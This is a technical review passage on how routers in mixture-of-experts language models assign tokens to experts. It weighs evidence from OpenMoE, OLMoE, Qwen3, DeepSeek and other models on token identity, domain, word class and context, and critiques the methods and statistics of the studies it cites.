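*OpenMoE* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest claim for token identity. Its main model has 8 billion parameters and routes each token to two of 32 experts in each MoE layer, alongside an ordinary FFN that processes every token. Every sixth of the model's 24 blocks has an MoE layer, for a total of four. Xue and colleagues grouped text in several ways and plotted each expert's share of every group in the third MoE layer.

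| Grouping | Result |
|---|---|
| Domains such as code, books and encyclopedia articles | Nearly uniform; expert 21 slightly favours code and expert 10 books |
| Assembly, Blitzmax, Java and Python | No significant specialization |
| Translations of the same talks into 12 languages | Clear preferences |
| Chatbot tasks such as writing, coding and mathematics | Some preferences, strongest for mathematics |
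| Position in the text | Some preferences, similar for neighbouring positions |
| Token ID | Very strong preferences for a few experts |

The last row includes the token "ed", which ends many different verbs, and "an", which can be an article or the start of "another". The router sent both to the same few experts although their contexts varied widely. Xue and colleagues called this pattern context-independent specialization, meaning that routing depends on the token ID and hardly at all on the surrounding text. They found that the expert assignments barely changed between checkpoints saved during training.

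Token IDs could also explain much of the result for languages, because words from different languages usually have different IDs in the model's vocabulary of about 256,000 entries. Simplified and traditional Chinese, which share many characters, both favoured experts 5 and 16. But Japanese and Korean, whose scripts have little in common, both favoured expert 14. A router can send different tokens to one expert if their vectors are similar, so similarity between tokens may matter as well as identity. The lists of each expert's top tokens support this. Expert 31's list includes "can", "will" and "would", and expert 30's includes "have", "has" and "had".

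The lists may also explain why expert 21 received an unusually large share of code and mathematics. Xue and colleagues found that it strongly favours the equals sign, the newline and "and", which they argue are more frequent in code and mathematics. The expert would then receive a larger share of these texts even if the router treated each token the same way everywhere. "And" fits this explanation less well because it is common in all English prose. Xue and colleagues did not test the explanation directly by checking whether an equals sign in a book reaches expert 21 as often as one in a program.

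Plots of this kind cannot rule out an effect of context. When the model routes each token to two experts, context has no influence on a token that always goes to the same two. If the token's occurrences are spread evenly over four experts, context could determine which two run each time. Both cases look like a strong preference for a few experts on a chart of 32. Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* that OpenMoE's figures pool all occurrences of a token and do not compare its routes in different contexts.

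They also object that the analysis covers a single layer. Xue and colleagues chose the third MoE layer because they saw no significant differences between layers, but they do not report measuring those differences. In an appendix, they compared how unevenly the router spreads each token ID and each text position over the experts, excluding tokens that occur 128 times or fewer. Token IDs were spread more unevenly. This shows that the token matters more than its position, but the test is easy to pass because every position contains a mixture of words.

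It is also unclear whether the finding holds for well-trained models. OpenMoE was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, and for most of that training about half of the text was code. It scored about 26 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25 percent. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) attributes the context-independent pattern to insufficient training, and reports that in the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" is routed to partly different experts in everyday text and in code. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that the middle layers of four newer models use many of the same experts for all languages.

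Xue and colleagues repeated the token test on two other models. Experts in DeepSeekMoE had the same clear preferences but those in Mixtral did not, which they attribute to Mixtral's experts probably having started as copies of parts of a trained dense model. Experts hardly divide text by domain in either Mixtral or OpenMoE, but of the two, only OpenMoE routes by token ID.

### Word classes in six models (December 2024)

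In *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024) tested the syntactic claim more systematically. They ran six models on 5,000 English sentences (about 116,000 tokens) in which every word has a part-of-speech label, such as noun, verb or determiner. When a word has several tokens, each token gets the word's label.

For each part of speech in each layer, they found the k experts that handle most of its tokens, where k is the number of experts the model selects per token, and calculated the percentage of its tokens that these experts handle. The percentage would be 100 if every token of that part of speech ran on the same k experts. They also trained a small neural network to predict a token's part of speech from its routing path, which is the list of experts selected for it in all layers.

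| Model | Experts selected | Score | Score under uniform routing | Accuracy from path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 4 of 16 | 51.9 | 25.0 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 50.2 | 25.0 | 0.84 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 48.5 | 12.5 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 6 of 64 | 43.6 | 9.4 | 0.80 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 38.9 | 6.7 | 0.82 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 48.8 | 12.5 | 0.75 |

All six scores are far above the uniform level, but that level is easy to exceed because the measure selects the busiest experts after the tokens have been routed. If two of Mixtral's eight experts handled half of all tokens, every part of speech would score at least 50 even without any specialization. The same score computed over all tokens would be a better baseline.

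Differences between parts of speech are more informative, since an uneven load would raise all their scores alike. In Qwen1.5-MoE, punctuation scored 57, conjunctions such as "and" 49 and determiners such as "the" 44, while nouns, verbs and adverbs scored between 27 and 29. Routing by token ID would produce the same pattern, because English has only a few dozen conjunctions and determiners, many of them very common, which can easily concentrate on a few experts, while its many thousands of nouns will spread out. Pronouns fit this explanation less well, since they are also few but scored only 38, about the same as proper names.

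The accuracies also leave open whether routers capture syntax, because a routing path that reveals which word a token belongs to reveals its likely part of speech too, even if the router ignores grammar. Antoine and colleagues conclude that routers do capture syntactic information, since the small network that predicts part of speech from the path is not given the word itself. But they also report that always guessing a word's most common part of speech is right 91 percent of the time, and predictions from routing paths were all less accurate.

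A token's path through the experts reveals a great deal about its identity. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a network to identify a token from its expert selections in the 24 layers of gpt-oss-20b. The network identified the exact token 63.1 percent of the time, from a vocabulary of about 201,000. This result does not show that token identity determines the path, because each layer can select any of 35,960 sets of four experts, so a path through 24 layers can reflect both the token and much of its context.

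Antoine and colleagues' data split also favours word recognition, because they assigned individual tokens at random to the training and test sets, so the same word can appear in both. Holding out every occurrence of certain words would show whether the network had learned anything about grammar. So would a separate score for words like "light" that can be several parts of speech. However, the accuracies may understate what the paths contain, because the network received the experts' arbitrary numbers as ordinary quantities.

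### Token lists from 2026

In 2026, Silvestre Lopez re-examined three of the six models, OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeekMoE. In all three, experts mainly specialized in content words, function words, punctuation or capitalized tokens. The expert with the strongest preference for a topic received that topic's tokens at only 1.6 to 2.3 times the uniform rate. In OLMoE, that range would mean an expert processes 20 to 29 percent of a topic's tokens instead of 12.5 percent. This preference is noticeable, but differences in vocabulary alone can produce one of this size.

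In *Self-Routing*, Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026) found similar groups in a model with no learned router. Each hidden state in their 12-layer model has 768 entries, and the last eight serve as the scores for eight experts. The model performed about as well as one with an ordinary router. They ran it on about 4.5 million tokens of web text and listed the 20 token IDs that each expert received most often. From the middle layers onward, the listed tokens fell into groups of punctuation, function words, numbers and word fragments. Training can therefore produce a division by token type through the hidden states alone.

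The lists for the early layers were less orderly, which is surprising if token identity matters most near the input. But in the first two layers, tokens were spread across the eight experts about as unevenly as if only two were in use, so these layers could hardly have sorted tokens into eight groups.

Lists of the most frequent tokens also need a baseline. Suppose commas make up 4 percent of the tokens in a text and an expert with an average load receives only 5 percent of them, well below the 12.5 percent expected from uniform routing. Commas are still 1.6 percent of the tokens the expert processes, which could easily put them among its 20 most frequent tokens. Dividing each token's frequency within the expert by its frequency in the whole text would remove this effect.

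Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, studied whole paths instead of single experts, defining a token's path as its first-choice expert in every layer. Their small model had 24 layers with 16 experts each. Some paths carried mostly punctuation, and others carried names, expressions of time, function words or verbs of speech such as "said" and "explained". These groups appeared both with ordinary routers and when neighbouring layers shared one router.

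The evidence consists of word clouds for a few representative paths, and those paths probably cover little of the text. Gu and colleagues report an entropy of 22.2 bits for the paths of about 7 million tokens under ordinary routing. This is equivalent to about 4.8 million equally common paths, so a typical path carried only one or two tokens. There are about 10²⁹ possible paths, so 7 million tokens could use only a tiny fraction of them however the router worked, although Gu and colleagues emphasize how small that fraction is.

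*Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) tested a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a modified router on 10,000 tokens of web text. One expert handled 78 percent of code tokens and 65 percent of mathematical ones, and another handled 71 percent of proper nouns. The test identified code tokens by their programming syntax, so the preference for code is not clear evidence of a domain expert. Punctuation and function words were spread over many experts, whereas in most other studies they have the most concentrated routes. This difference suggests that the design of the router affects which kinds of token have fixed experts.

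Lasy and colleagues tested how well token statistics account for routing in gpt-oss-20b. They gave a language model a written description of an expert and had it predict which tokens the expert would process. Descriptions based on the tokens most often routed to the expert scored 0.30, while descriptions based on features of the hidden state, which can reflect context, scored 0.49. Some of these features may themselves respond to single words, so the gap does not directly measure the effect of context. Even so, a list of an expert's most common tokens leaves out much of what can be predicted about its routing.

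## Evidence that routing follows domain, and the experts that all domains share

An expert that is chosen more often for certain words can look like a domain expert, but some domain patterns are too strong for word frequencies to explain. The clearest example comes from OLMoE, a small open model with 64 experts per layer.

### Domain shares in OLMoE

Muennighoff and colleagues plotted the share of tokens each expert received from several sources, including GitHub code, arXiv papers, books, and C4, a collection of general web pages. For arXiv and GitHub, many experts were far above or below the 12.5 percent expected under uniform routing, and the two sources often used the same experts in layer 7. The first expert in layer 0 was the most extreme, receiving nearly 100 percent of arXiv tokens. C4 tokens were spread much more evenly across experts.

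Vocabulary alone cannot explain the layer 0 expert. If it receives nearly all arXiv tokens, it receives nearly every "the", "of" and comma in arXiv. A router that did not use context would send those tokens to the same expert in web pages too. Web pages consist largely of words that also occur in scientific papers, so the expert would also receive most of C4. Routing must therefore depend on context, which the first block's attention has already added to the hidden state. The relevant context could still be the papers' markup rather than their subject.

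Even so, "arXiv expert" would be a misleading name. arXiv makes up only about 0.5 percent of OLMoE's training data. An expert with an average load processes 12.5 percent of all tokens, so even if it processed every arXiv token, those would be only about 4 percent of its total.

The same arithmetic makes the even load on C4 weak evidence about specialization, though Muennighoff and colleagues reasonably take it as a sign that load balancing works. Web pages make up about 95 percent of the training data. If the load were perfectly balanced over that data, each expert would have to process between about 8 and 13 percent of the web text, no matter how much it processed from the other sources. Strong preferences can therefore show up only in the small sources, or in topics within the web pages.

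Muennighoff and colleagues made the same plots for Mixtral and found that each expert's share of tokens was close to the uniform 25 percent in every layer and domain. Like Xue and colleagues, they suspect that Mixtral's experts started as copies of one another and stayed similar. But preferences could also be harder to detect among eight large experts than among 64 small ones, so the comparison cannot show whether the result comes from how the experts started or from their number and size.

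OLMoE's experts also specialize more strongly in particular vocabulary than Mixtral's, and some of these specialties look like topics. In layer 7, one expert is the router's first choice for most occurrences of "Iraq", "Lebanon" and "Egypt", and another for "Sunday", "Christmas" and "rugby". A third specializes in family words such as "daughter" and "husband". It is among the three most used experts in that layer for text from books, which Muennighoff and colleagues attribute to how often books mention relatives. The expert with the strongest vocabulary specialization, at about 90 percent on average, receives many characters from scripts such as Cyrillic and Devanagari. It also processes a substantial part of Wikipedia. Those characters probably don't account for all of its Wikipedia tokens, because they are rare in English articles, even though such articles give foreign names in their original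 script.

In the later layers, the choice of expert correlates more strongly with the token the model is about to predict than with the current input token. This is hard to explain if routing depends on token ID alone, since the prediction depends on context.

Muennighoff and colleagues also broke the vocabulary results down by source. Of the token IDs from GitHub that regularly reached one expert, about 40 percent went there almost every time. These fixed routes were most common in GitHub and arXiv. They report only how concentrated the routes were within each source. Comparing the routes of the same token ID across sources would have separated the effect of vocabulary from that of context.

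### Isolation scores in larger models

Wang and colleagues applied the *DBES* metrics to five larger models. Domain isolation ranges from 0, when a domain uses the experts just as the others do, to 1, when it shares none with them. The means in this table are over the nine dataset partitions.

| Model | Experts selected | Isolation, lowest to highest | Mean isolation | Mean routing specialization |
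|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 8 of 128 | 0.44–0.64 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 8 of 128 | 0.38–0.58 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 8 of 128 | 0.37–0.58 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.6 | 8 of 160 | 0.26–0.42 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 of 256 | 0.22–0.40 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the Qwen3 models divide their experts by domain, while DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.6 share experts across domains. The most isolated domain was law in Qwen3-30B-Instruct and medicine in the other two Qwen3 models. Medicine's isolation would be higher without its near-duplicate partition, rising from 0.58 to about 0.66 in Qwen3-235B. A general-knowledge partition, which mixes several disciplines, had the lowest isolation in every model.

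The two kinds of score in the table are related, because isolation depends on how strongly each domain prefers its favourite expert. Suppose one domain sends 40 percent of its tokens to the first of four experts and 20 percent to each of the others, and another domain favours the second expert just as strongly. The isolation is 0.14. If each domain instead sends 70 percent to its favourite and 10 percent to each of the others, the isolation rises to 0.69, although the favourites are the same. DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.6 use their experts more evenly within each domain, so they would score lower on isolation even if their domains had favourites as distinct as those in Qwen3.

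DeepSeek-R1's low score is still surprising, because it has a shared expert, which should help the routed experts specialize, while Qwen3 has none. The two models' developers also balanced the load differently, which may matter more than the shared expert.

Differences in the generated text may also affect the scores. Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before answering, routes tokens less evenly than the Instruct version of the same model in eight of the nine partitions. Wang and colleagues interpret this as stronger specialization. But its isolation is lower than the Instruct version's in seven of the nine, including law (0.53 versus 0.64) and one of the two programming sets (0.41 versus 0.54). This may be because the first 1,024 tokens of written-out reasoning look much alike in any subject.

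Wang and colleagues also used the metrics to choose groups of experts for medicine and law, then fine-tuned Qwen3-30B with an extra term that rewarded the router for selecting them. Accuracy in those domains rose from 66 to 94.48 percent, a gain of about 28 percentage points, though they call it an absolute gain of 42.8 percent. They don't report results for a model fine-tuned on the same text without the extra term, so the improvement could come from the additional training.

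### Domain experts and driver experts

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, identified general, domain and driver experts in Mixtral, DeepSeekMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE. They ran the models on television dialogue labelled by emotion, the MMLU exam questions, and grade-school math word problems. General experts are about equally active on all three datasets, while a domain expert runs more often, and with more certainty, on one of them. Driver experts have a large effect on the output. Hu and colleagues found them by shifting the router's logits slightly and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. An expert can be both a domain expert and a driver.

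General experts accounted for most activations on every dataset, and only a minority of experts had a strong preference. Domain and driver experts played a larger part in the emotion and mathematics tasks than in MMLU, partly because of how Hu and colleagues defined the domains. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so an expert specializing in law would run on only a small part of it and could easily be misclassified as a general expert.

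Their score for domain experts has two further problems. It multiplies the rate at which an expert runs in a domain by its certainty, 1 − H, where H is the average of −p log p and p is the expert's weight among the selected experts. But −p log p is small when p is close to either 1 or 0. With natural logarithms, an expert with a weight of 0.9 has a certainty of 0.91, and one with a weight of 0.05 still has 0.85. The score is also computed for one domain at a time, so an expert that runs on everything scores high in every domain.

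Hu and colleagues define domain experts by their high scores, but in discussing their results they treat unusually low scores as the sign of specialization. They therefore describe Mixtral as the most specialized of the three models, which contradicts the nearly flat shares found by Jiang and colleagues and by Muennighoff and colleagues. Hu and colleagues' finding that most experts are general fits the other evidence better than their ranking of the models does.

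They also list tokens that the router associates with each type. On MMLU, the tokens for domain experts include "revolution", "hypertension" and "treaty", and those for drivers include "what", "how", "because" and "therefore". The contrast is weaker in mathematics, where "sum" and "average" are on both lists. Raising or lowering the weights of either type changed the models' accuracy, though not necessarily for the reason implied by their labels.

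### The standing committee

The strongest evidence that all domains share some experts comes from another team's paper, *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The team sorted the MMLU subjects into nine domains, such as mathematics, physics, humanities, and business and law. They ran OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on the questions and averaged the router's weights for each expert over each domain. For each domain and layer, they listed the k experts with the highest average weight, where k is the number of experts the model selects per token.

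The mean Jaccard overlap between the domains' lists was about 0.87 in all three models, so two lists of eight experts typically had seven or eight in common.

From these lists, Wang and colleagues selected what they call a standing committee for each layer. An expert is a candidate if it is on the lists of more than 80 percent of domains, or at least eight of the nine. The committee consists of the candidates that no other candidate beats on both average rank and steadiness of rank.

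| | OLMoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts selected | 8 of 64 | 6 of 64 | 8 of 128 |
| Mean Jaccard overlap | 0.874 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Lowest Jaccard overlap | 0.796 | 0.710 | 0.530 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.896 | 0.921 | 0.947 |
| Gini if k experts share all weight equally | 0.875 | 0.906 | 0.938 |
| Largest committee share of weight | 44.0% (3 experts) | 70.5% (4 experts) | 67.0% (5 experts) |
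| Same number of experts under an equal split among k | 37.5% | 66.7% | 62.5% |

The committees have two to five members in the layers that Wang and colleagues present as representative, and one to five in the full results. They are small partly because of the selection rule. In the first layer of OLMoE, for example, one expert ranks first in all nine domains. No other expert can beat it on either criterion, so the committee has one member, even if the domains share many other experts.

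The committees carry most of the routing weight in only 10 of 26 layers in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 5 of 48 in Qwen3 and none of the 16 in OLMoE, despite the claim in the abstract that the committee "consistently captures the majority of routing mass". The highest share, 70.5 percent, belongs to four experts in a layer that selects six. That is only slightly more than the 66.7 percent that any four would carry if the same six experts ran every time with equal weights.

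The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, adds little to the overlap result. It is 0 when all experts carry the same weight and close to 1 when one expert carries everything. If k of E experts share all the weight equally, it is 1 − k/E, which is only slightly below the reported value for each model. So once the same k experts handle nearly every prompt, the coefficient has to be about this high. Wang and colleagues also argue that larger pools of experts strengthen the dominance of a few, citing the fact that Qwen3 has the highest coefficient. But the formula alone gives Qwen3 a higher coefficient than OLMoE, because Qwen3 has twice as many experts and selects the same number.

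What remains is the overlap itself, which is a large effect. Its meaning depends on which tokens Wang and colleagues counted.

### One token per prompt

By default, Wang and colleagues recorded the router's weights only at the last token of each prompt. They do not give the wording of their prompts, but multiple-choice prompts often end with a fixed phrase such as "Answer:". If theirs did, they compared all nine domains on the same final token. A router could send that token to the same experts in every domain even if it had strong domain preferences on other tokens. The overlap of 0.87 would then be evidence only that the subject has little influence on where the router sends the final token.

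The load in OLMoE supports this reading. Muennighoff and colleagues found that its experts share the tokens of C4 fairly evenly, which would give a low Gini coefficient, while Wang and colleagues measured a coefficient of 0.896 for a model with the same design. Both results can be true if a small group of experts dominates at one position in the prompt and other groups dominate elsewhere. Because a model can route all its final tokens to a few experts and still have a perfectly balanced load, Wang and colleagues' result is weak support for their suggestion that load balancing works against the way models naturally organize themselves.

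A supplementary test on C4 avoids most of this problem, because web texts do not end with a common phrase. But it covers only DeepSeek-V2-Lite and replaces the subjects with four language groups: European, Asian, Middle Eastern, and the remaining two languages, English and Russian. It therefore tests whether languages, rather than subjects, share experts. Wang and colleagues again found committees of one to four experts, which carried between 12 and 66 percent of the weight.

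They take this as confirmation that the committee is a general feature of the model. However, a general committee should have the same members on both datasets. In the 14 layers with results for both, the MMLU committees have 32 members in total, and only 8 of them are also in the C4 committee for the same layer, with no more than one in any layer. Chance would produce about one match over all 14 layers, so a few experts seem prominent on very different text. Whether the other 24 members are in the committee depends on the kind of text or token.

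Committee membership also depends on k, the number of experts selected. When Wang and colleagues changed k in OLMoE from 8 to 6, only 39 percent of the original committee remained, and at k = 4, 17 percent did. They point out that retention peaks at k = 8, but this is guaranteed because the committee is being compared with itself at that setting.

In a small case study, Wang and colleagues looked beyond the last token. Words such as "which", "suppose", "the" and "in" repeatedly went to committee experts, while chemical symbols and financial jargon were spread over many experts. They conclude that the committee handles reasoning and grammar, and that outer experts handle domain knowledge. This is consistent with Hu and colleagues' finding linking question words to their driver experts. But Wang and colleagues counted a link between a word and an expert only if it appeared in at least three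 of the nine domains. Common function words can easily meet that condition, but a chemical symbol may hardly occur in three domains, so it could fail even if it always went to the same expert. Masking committee experts damages the model's answers, but Wang and colleagues did not systematically compare this with masking other experts that are used as heavily.

### How a shared core and domain preferences fit together

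A layer can have both a shared core and experts with strong domain preferences, because top-k routing selects several experts for every token. Suppose a layer selects eight experts per token, and seven are the same in every domain while the eighth is different in each. Any two domains then share seven of the nine experts they use between them, an overlap of 0.78, which looks like a committee shared by all domains. Yet each domain's eighth expert processes every token from that domain and none from the others, which is perfect domain specialization.

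Layer 11 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one of the layers that Wang, Xu and colleagues describe in detail, looks like a looser version of this. The experts below made the top six in that layer.

| Experts | Domains in which each is in the top six |
|---|---|
| 28, 43 and 54 | 9 of 9 |
| 47 | 7 |
| 16 | 6 |
| 62 | 5 |
| 8 and 35 | 3 each |
| 1 | 1 |

In layer 11, three experts appear in every domain, and the remaining three places are filled from six others. In layer 3, the same six experts fill all the places in all nine domains. The counts for layer 11 imply that two domains share about 4.4 of six experts on average, a Jaccard overlap of about 0.6. This is well below the model's mean of 0.867 and also below 0.710, the lowest value the study reports. The study does not explain this discrepancy.

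If the load is balanced, tokens cannot all share the same core of this kind. In OLMoE, an expert that ran on every token would carry eight times the average load. Different kinds of token could still have different cores, such as one group of experts for final colons and another for articles, while the domain influences which experts fill the other places. This would reconcile the fixed routes that Xue and colleagues found for single tokens with the domain preferences in OLMoE.

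It would also explain why two studies of the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 design seem to disagree. *The Illusion of Specialization* reports that domains share most of their top experts, but *DBES* reports a mean isolation of 0.56 for the Instruct version. *The Illusion of Specialization* used one token at the end of each prompt, where a common core of experts is most likely, while *DBES* used every token of the answers.

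Zhou and colleagues found both shared and domain-preferring parts in the same layers of six models. They scored every neuron (hidden unit) inside the experts by the size of its contribution on each of nine groups of text, and listed the top 6.25 percent for each group. On average, only 28 to 40 percent of the neurons on a list were exclusive to it. These exclusive neurons were concentrated in certain experts. For each group, 13 to 23 percent of the experts held significantly more of its exclusive neurons than their overall count would predict, and together these experts held 66 to 83 percent of those neurons.

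Zhou and colleagues then checked where the router sent new documents. The experts chosen for a group of text received a larger share of that group's routing than of the other groups'.

| Model | Extra share of routing from the experts' own group |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 26.0 points |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 20.7 points |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 19.6 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 19.2 points |
| OLMoE | 13.5 points |
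| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3.7 points |

Every model processed the same documents, so differences in generated text cannot explain these results. The results confirm that Qwen3 has strong domain preferences, but they do not support a clear division between model families, since GLM-4.7-Flash is level with two of the Qwen models and Qwen1.5-MoE is far below them.

The link between neurons and routing is partly built into the method, because a neuron's score includes the weight the router gives its expert. An expert that runs often on medical text tends to have high-scoring medical neurons for that reason alone. When Zhou and colleagues divided each score by the number of times the expert ran, the median correlation between an expert's neurons and its routing preference fell from a range of 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38, but it stayed positive in every model.

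These experts still process text from several domains. Lasy and colleagues suggest why training might favour such mixtures. If an expert handles two topics that seldom occur together, their computations rarely interfere, whereas those for closely related topics would interfere because the topics often occur together. The argument draws on the theory of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by letting unrelated features share them. If the argument is right, an expert with a clear preference for medical text would be quite likely to have a second, unrelated speciality.

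## How context changes the route from early to late layers

A hidden state starts as the token's embedding, the vector that the model looks up from the token ID, and each block adds context to it. An early router's choice of experts therefore depends mostly on the token itself, while a later router's choice can depend on the whole sentence. Two studies of the same model can reach different conclusions about whether routing depends mainly on the token or on context because they examined different layers.

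### What reaches the router at each depth

Because the hidden state is a sum, every router score is a sum too. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, used this fact to trace each logit back to its sources. If Pᵢ is row i of the router's matrix, the logit of expert i is

gᵢ = Pᵢ·e + Σ Pᵢ·a + Σ Pᵢ·m

where e is the token's embedding, the a's are the outputs of all attention layers so far, and the m's are the outputs of all earlier MoE layers. Normalization rescales every term in the same way.

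Take the four-expert router from the first section, and suppose that the embedding is (2, 1) and attention adds (−3, 1).

| Expert | From the embedding | From attention | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

The router would choose experts 1 and 2 from the embedding alone, but adding attention's contribution makes it choose experts 2 and 3. Adding the same amount to all four logits would not change which experts run, so Li and colleagues measure a source's influence by the variance of its scores across the experts. In this example, the variance is 1.25 for the embedding and 8.05 for attention.

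They applied this measure to web text in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B. The embedding's influence was strong in the first two MoE layers, then fell rapidly with depth. Attention mattered most in the early layers. In OLMoE, earlier experts' outputs generally outweighed those of attention from the fifth layer onward. When Li and colleagues removed the contribution of one particular expert in OLMoE's second layer from the router scores, the ranking of the selected experts changed markedly in layers 5, 10 and 15, while removing that of any other expert in the layer had little effect.

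These figures measure only direct influence. An early expert computes its output from a hidden state that is still mostly the token's embedding, so influence attributed to the expert can still reflect the token's identity. The texts were also only 32 tokens long, which limited the available context.

### Similar hidden states get similar scores

In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick start from the observation that the router is a linear map. The scores of two tokens i and j differ by P(hᵢ − hⱼ), so if the hidden states are close, the scores must be close. In the toy router, moving from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1) changes no logit by more than 0.1. Their Proposition 1 puts a limit on the difference:

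‖Phᵢ − Phⱼ‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ · ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

The double bars mean the length of a vector or, for a matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Π projects onto the r directions in which a sample of hidden states is strongest, and I − Π keeps the rest. The proof splits hᵢ − hⱼ into these two parts, applies P to each, and uses the fact that the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. When nearly all the variation lies in the r main directions, the last term is negligible, and the distance between the hidden states within those directions limits the distance between the scores.

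The limit doesn't apply to dissimilar hidden states, which may get similar scores or different ones. Suppose the toy hidden state had a third entry, and every row of P had a zero in that position. The states (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 50) would then get identical scores despite being far apart.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested whether tokens with similar hidden states get similar router scores, using the middle layer of five models and 16 passages of web text. For every pair of tokens, they plotted the distance between the hidden states against the distance between the router scores. No pair with similar hidden states had very different scores. As the hidden states grew further apart, the score differences ranged more widely, from small to large. A few outliers came from the first token of each passage, whose hidden state is unusually large.

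The abstract describes similarity of hidden states as both necessary and sufficient to explain similar expert usage. The triangle supports only sufficiency, since its lower right part consists of pairs with dissimilar states and similar scores. Similar states also ensure similar scores more strictly than they ensure the same selection of experts, because a tiny change can swap two experts that are nearly tied for the last place. This relationship holds for any linear router, even an untrained one, so determining how the experts specialize also requires finding out what makes two hidden states similar at a given layer.

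One reason for the lower right part of the triangle is that the router's scores depend on very little of the hidden state. A router with 128 experts has 128 rows, so its scores depend on at most 128 independent directions. If the hidden state has 2,048 entries, at least 1,920 directions have no effect on the scores. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) splits the hidden state into the part that affects the scores and the part that doesn't, and trains small classifiers to recover the language, the token ID and the position from each part in six models. At every layer, all three are mainly in the part that doesn't affect the scores. In the part that does, they are almost absent in the middle layers but present at the two ends of the model.

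Some of that gap is expected because the blind part gives a classifier many more dimensions to use. In a second test, which is less affected by this difference, Ye and colleagues sorted tokens in gpt-oss-20b into 32 clusters per layer and grouped those that stayed together from layer 8 to layer 16. Ten tokens from such a group had an average of 1.1 distinct token IDs when the clusters came from the blind part, 1.4 when they came from the whole hidden state, and 4.3 when they came from the visible part. In the middle layers, then, the hidden state as a whole still mostly reflects token identity, but the router reads a part of it in which different tokens with related uses lie close together.

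Herbst and colleagues found a compatible pattern in OLMoE, where routing specialization rises in the early layers and again, more strongly, in the middle layers. They interpret the second rise as specialization by meaning.

### The same token in different contexts

To separate the effect of context from that of the token, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared the experts selected for the same word, "apple", in everyday text and in code. In gpt-oss-20b, the two sets of experts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later layers. They found the same pattern for a six-token sentence placed in an everyday and a medical context. Both comparisons are illustrations, using one word and one sentence, and the paper shows the overlap in a picture without giving numbers.

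Hayashi and colleagues measured how context changes routing in a narrow kind of text. They had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which selects 8 of 256 routed experts, write a C function for sorting an array repeatedly from the same prompt, and obtained 851 complete programs. They grouped the programs that compiled to identical assembly code, so the programs in each group differed almost only in comments and blank lines. They then aligned corresponding positions in these programs and computed the Jaccard overlap of the selected experts.

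| Layer | Same token, equivalent programs | Same token, different programs | Different tokens, different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.828 | 0.709 | 0.101 |
| 8 | 0.664 | 0.495 | 0.190 |
| 14 | 0.618 | 0.485 | 0.223 |
| 20 | 0.597 | 0.437 | 0.194 |
| 26 | 0.575 | 0.433 | 0.188 |
| 34 | 0.666 | 0.483 | 0.156 |
| 38 | 0.616 | 0.401 | 0.118 |

The same token in two different programs shares about 6.6 of its 8 experts at layer 0 and about 4.9 at layer 20. Two different tokens share about 1.5 experts at layer 0 and 2.9 at layer 14. Context therefore makes the choice of experts less similar for occurrences of the same token and more similar for different tokens.

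Hayashi and colleagues conclude that token identity dominates near the input and context dominates in the middle layers, but their numbers support a weaker claim. At layer 14, the experts chosen for two occurrences of the same token still overlap more than twice as much as those chosen for two different tokens, and the same holds at every layer in the table. Part of the rise in overlap between different tokens also comes from one heavily used expert. At layer 14 this expert runs on 67 percent of all positions, so two random positions would both use it about 45 percent of the time, whatever their contexts. The random baseline of 0.016 doesn't account for this because it assumes that all 256 experts are used equally often.

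Another measurement in the same study is stronger evidence that context affects routing. Some pairs of programs share every token up to a certain point and then diverge. Just after the split, positions with the same token had an overlap of 0.578, or about 5.9 experts out of 8. Two hundred tokens later, the overlap had fallen to 0.294, or about 3.6 experts. The compared tokens were still identical, and only the text before them had become more different. The mix of tokens may also have changed, but average overlaps for different types of token ranged only from 0.52 to 0.69, too narrow a range to explain the drop. The measurement covered only 20 such pairs, all from one prompt.

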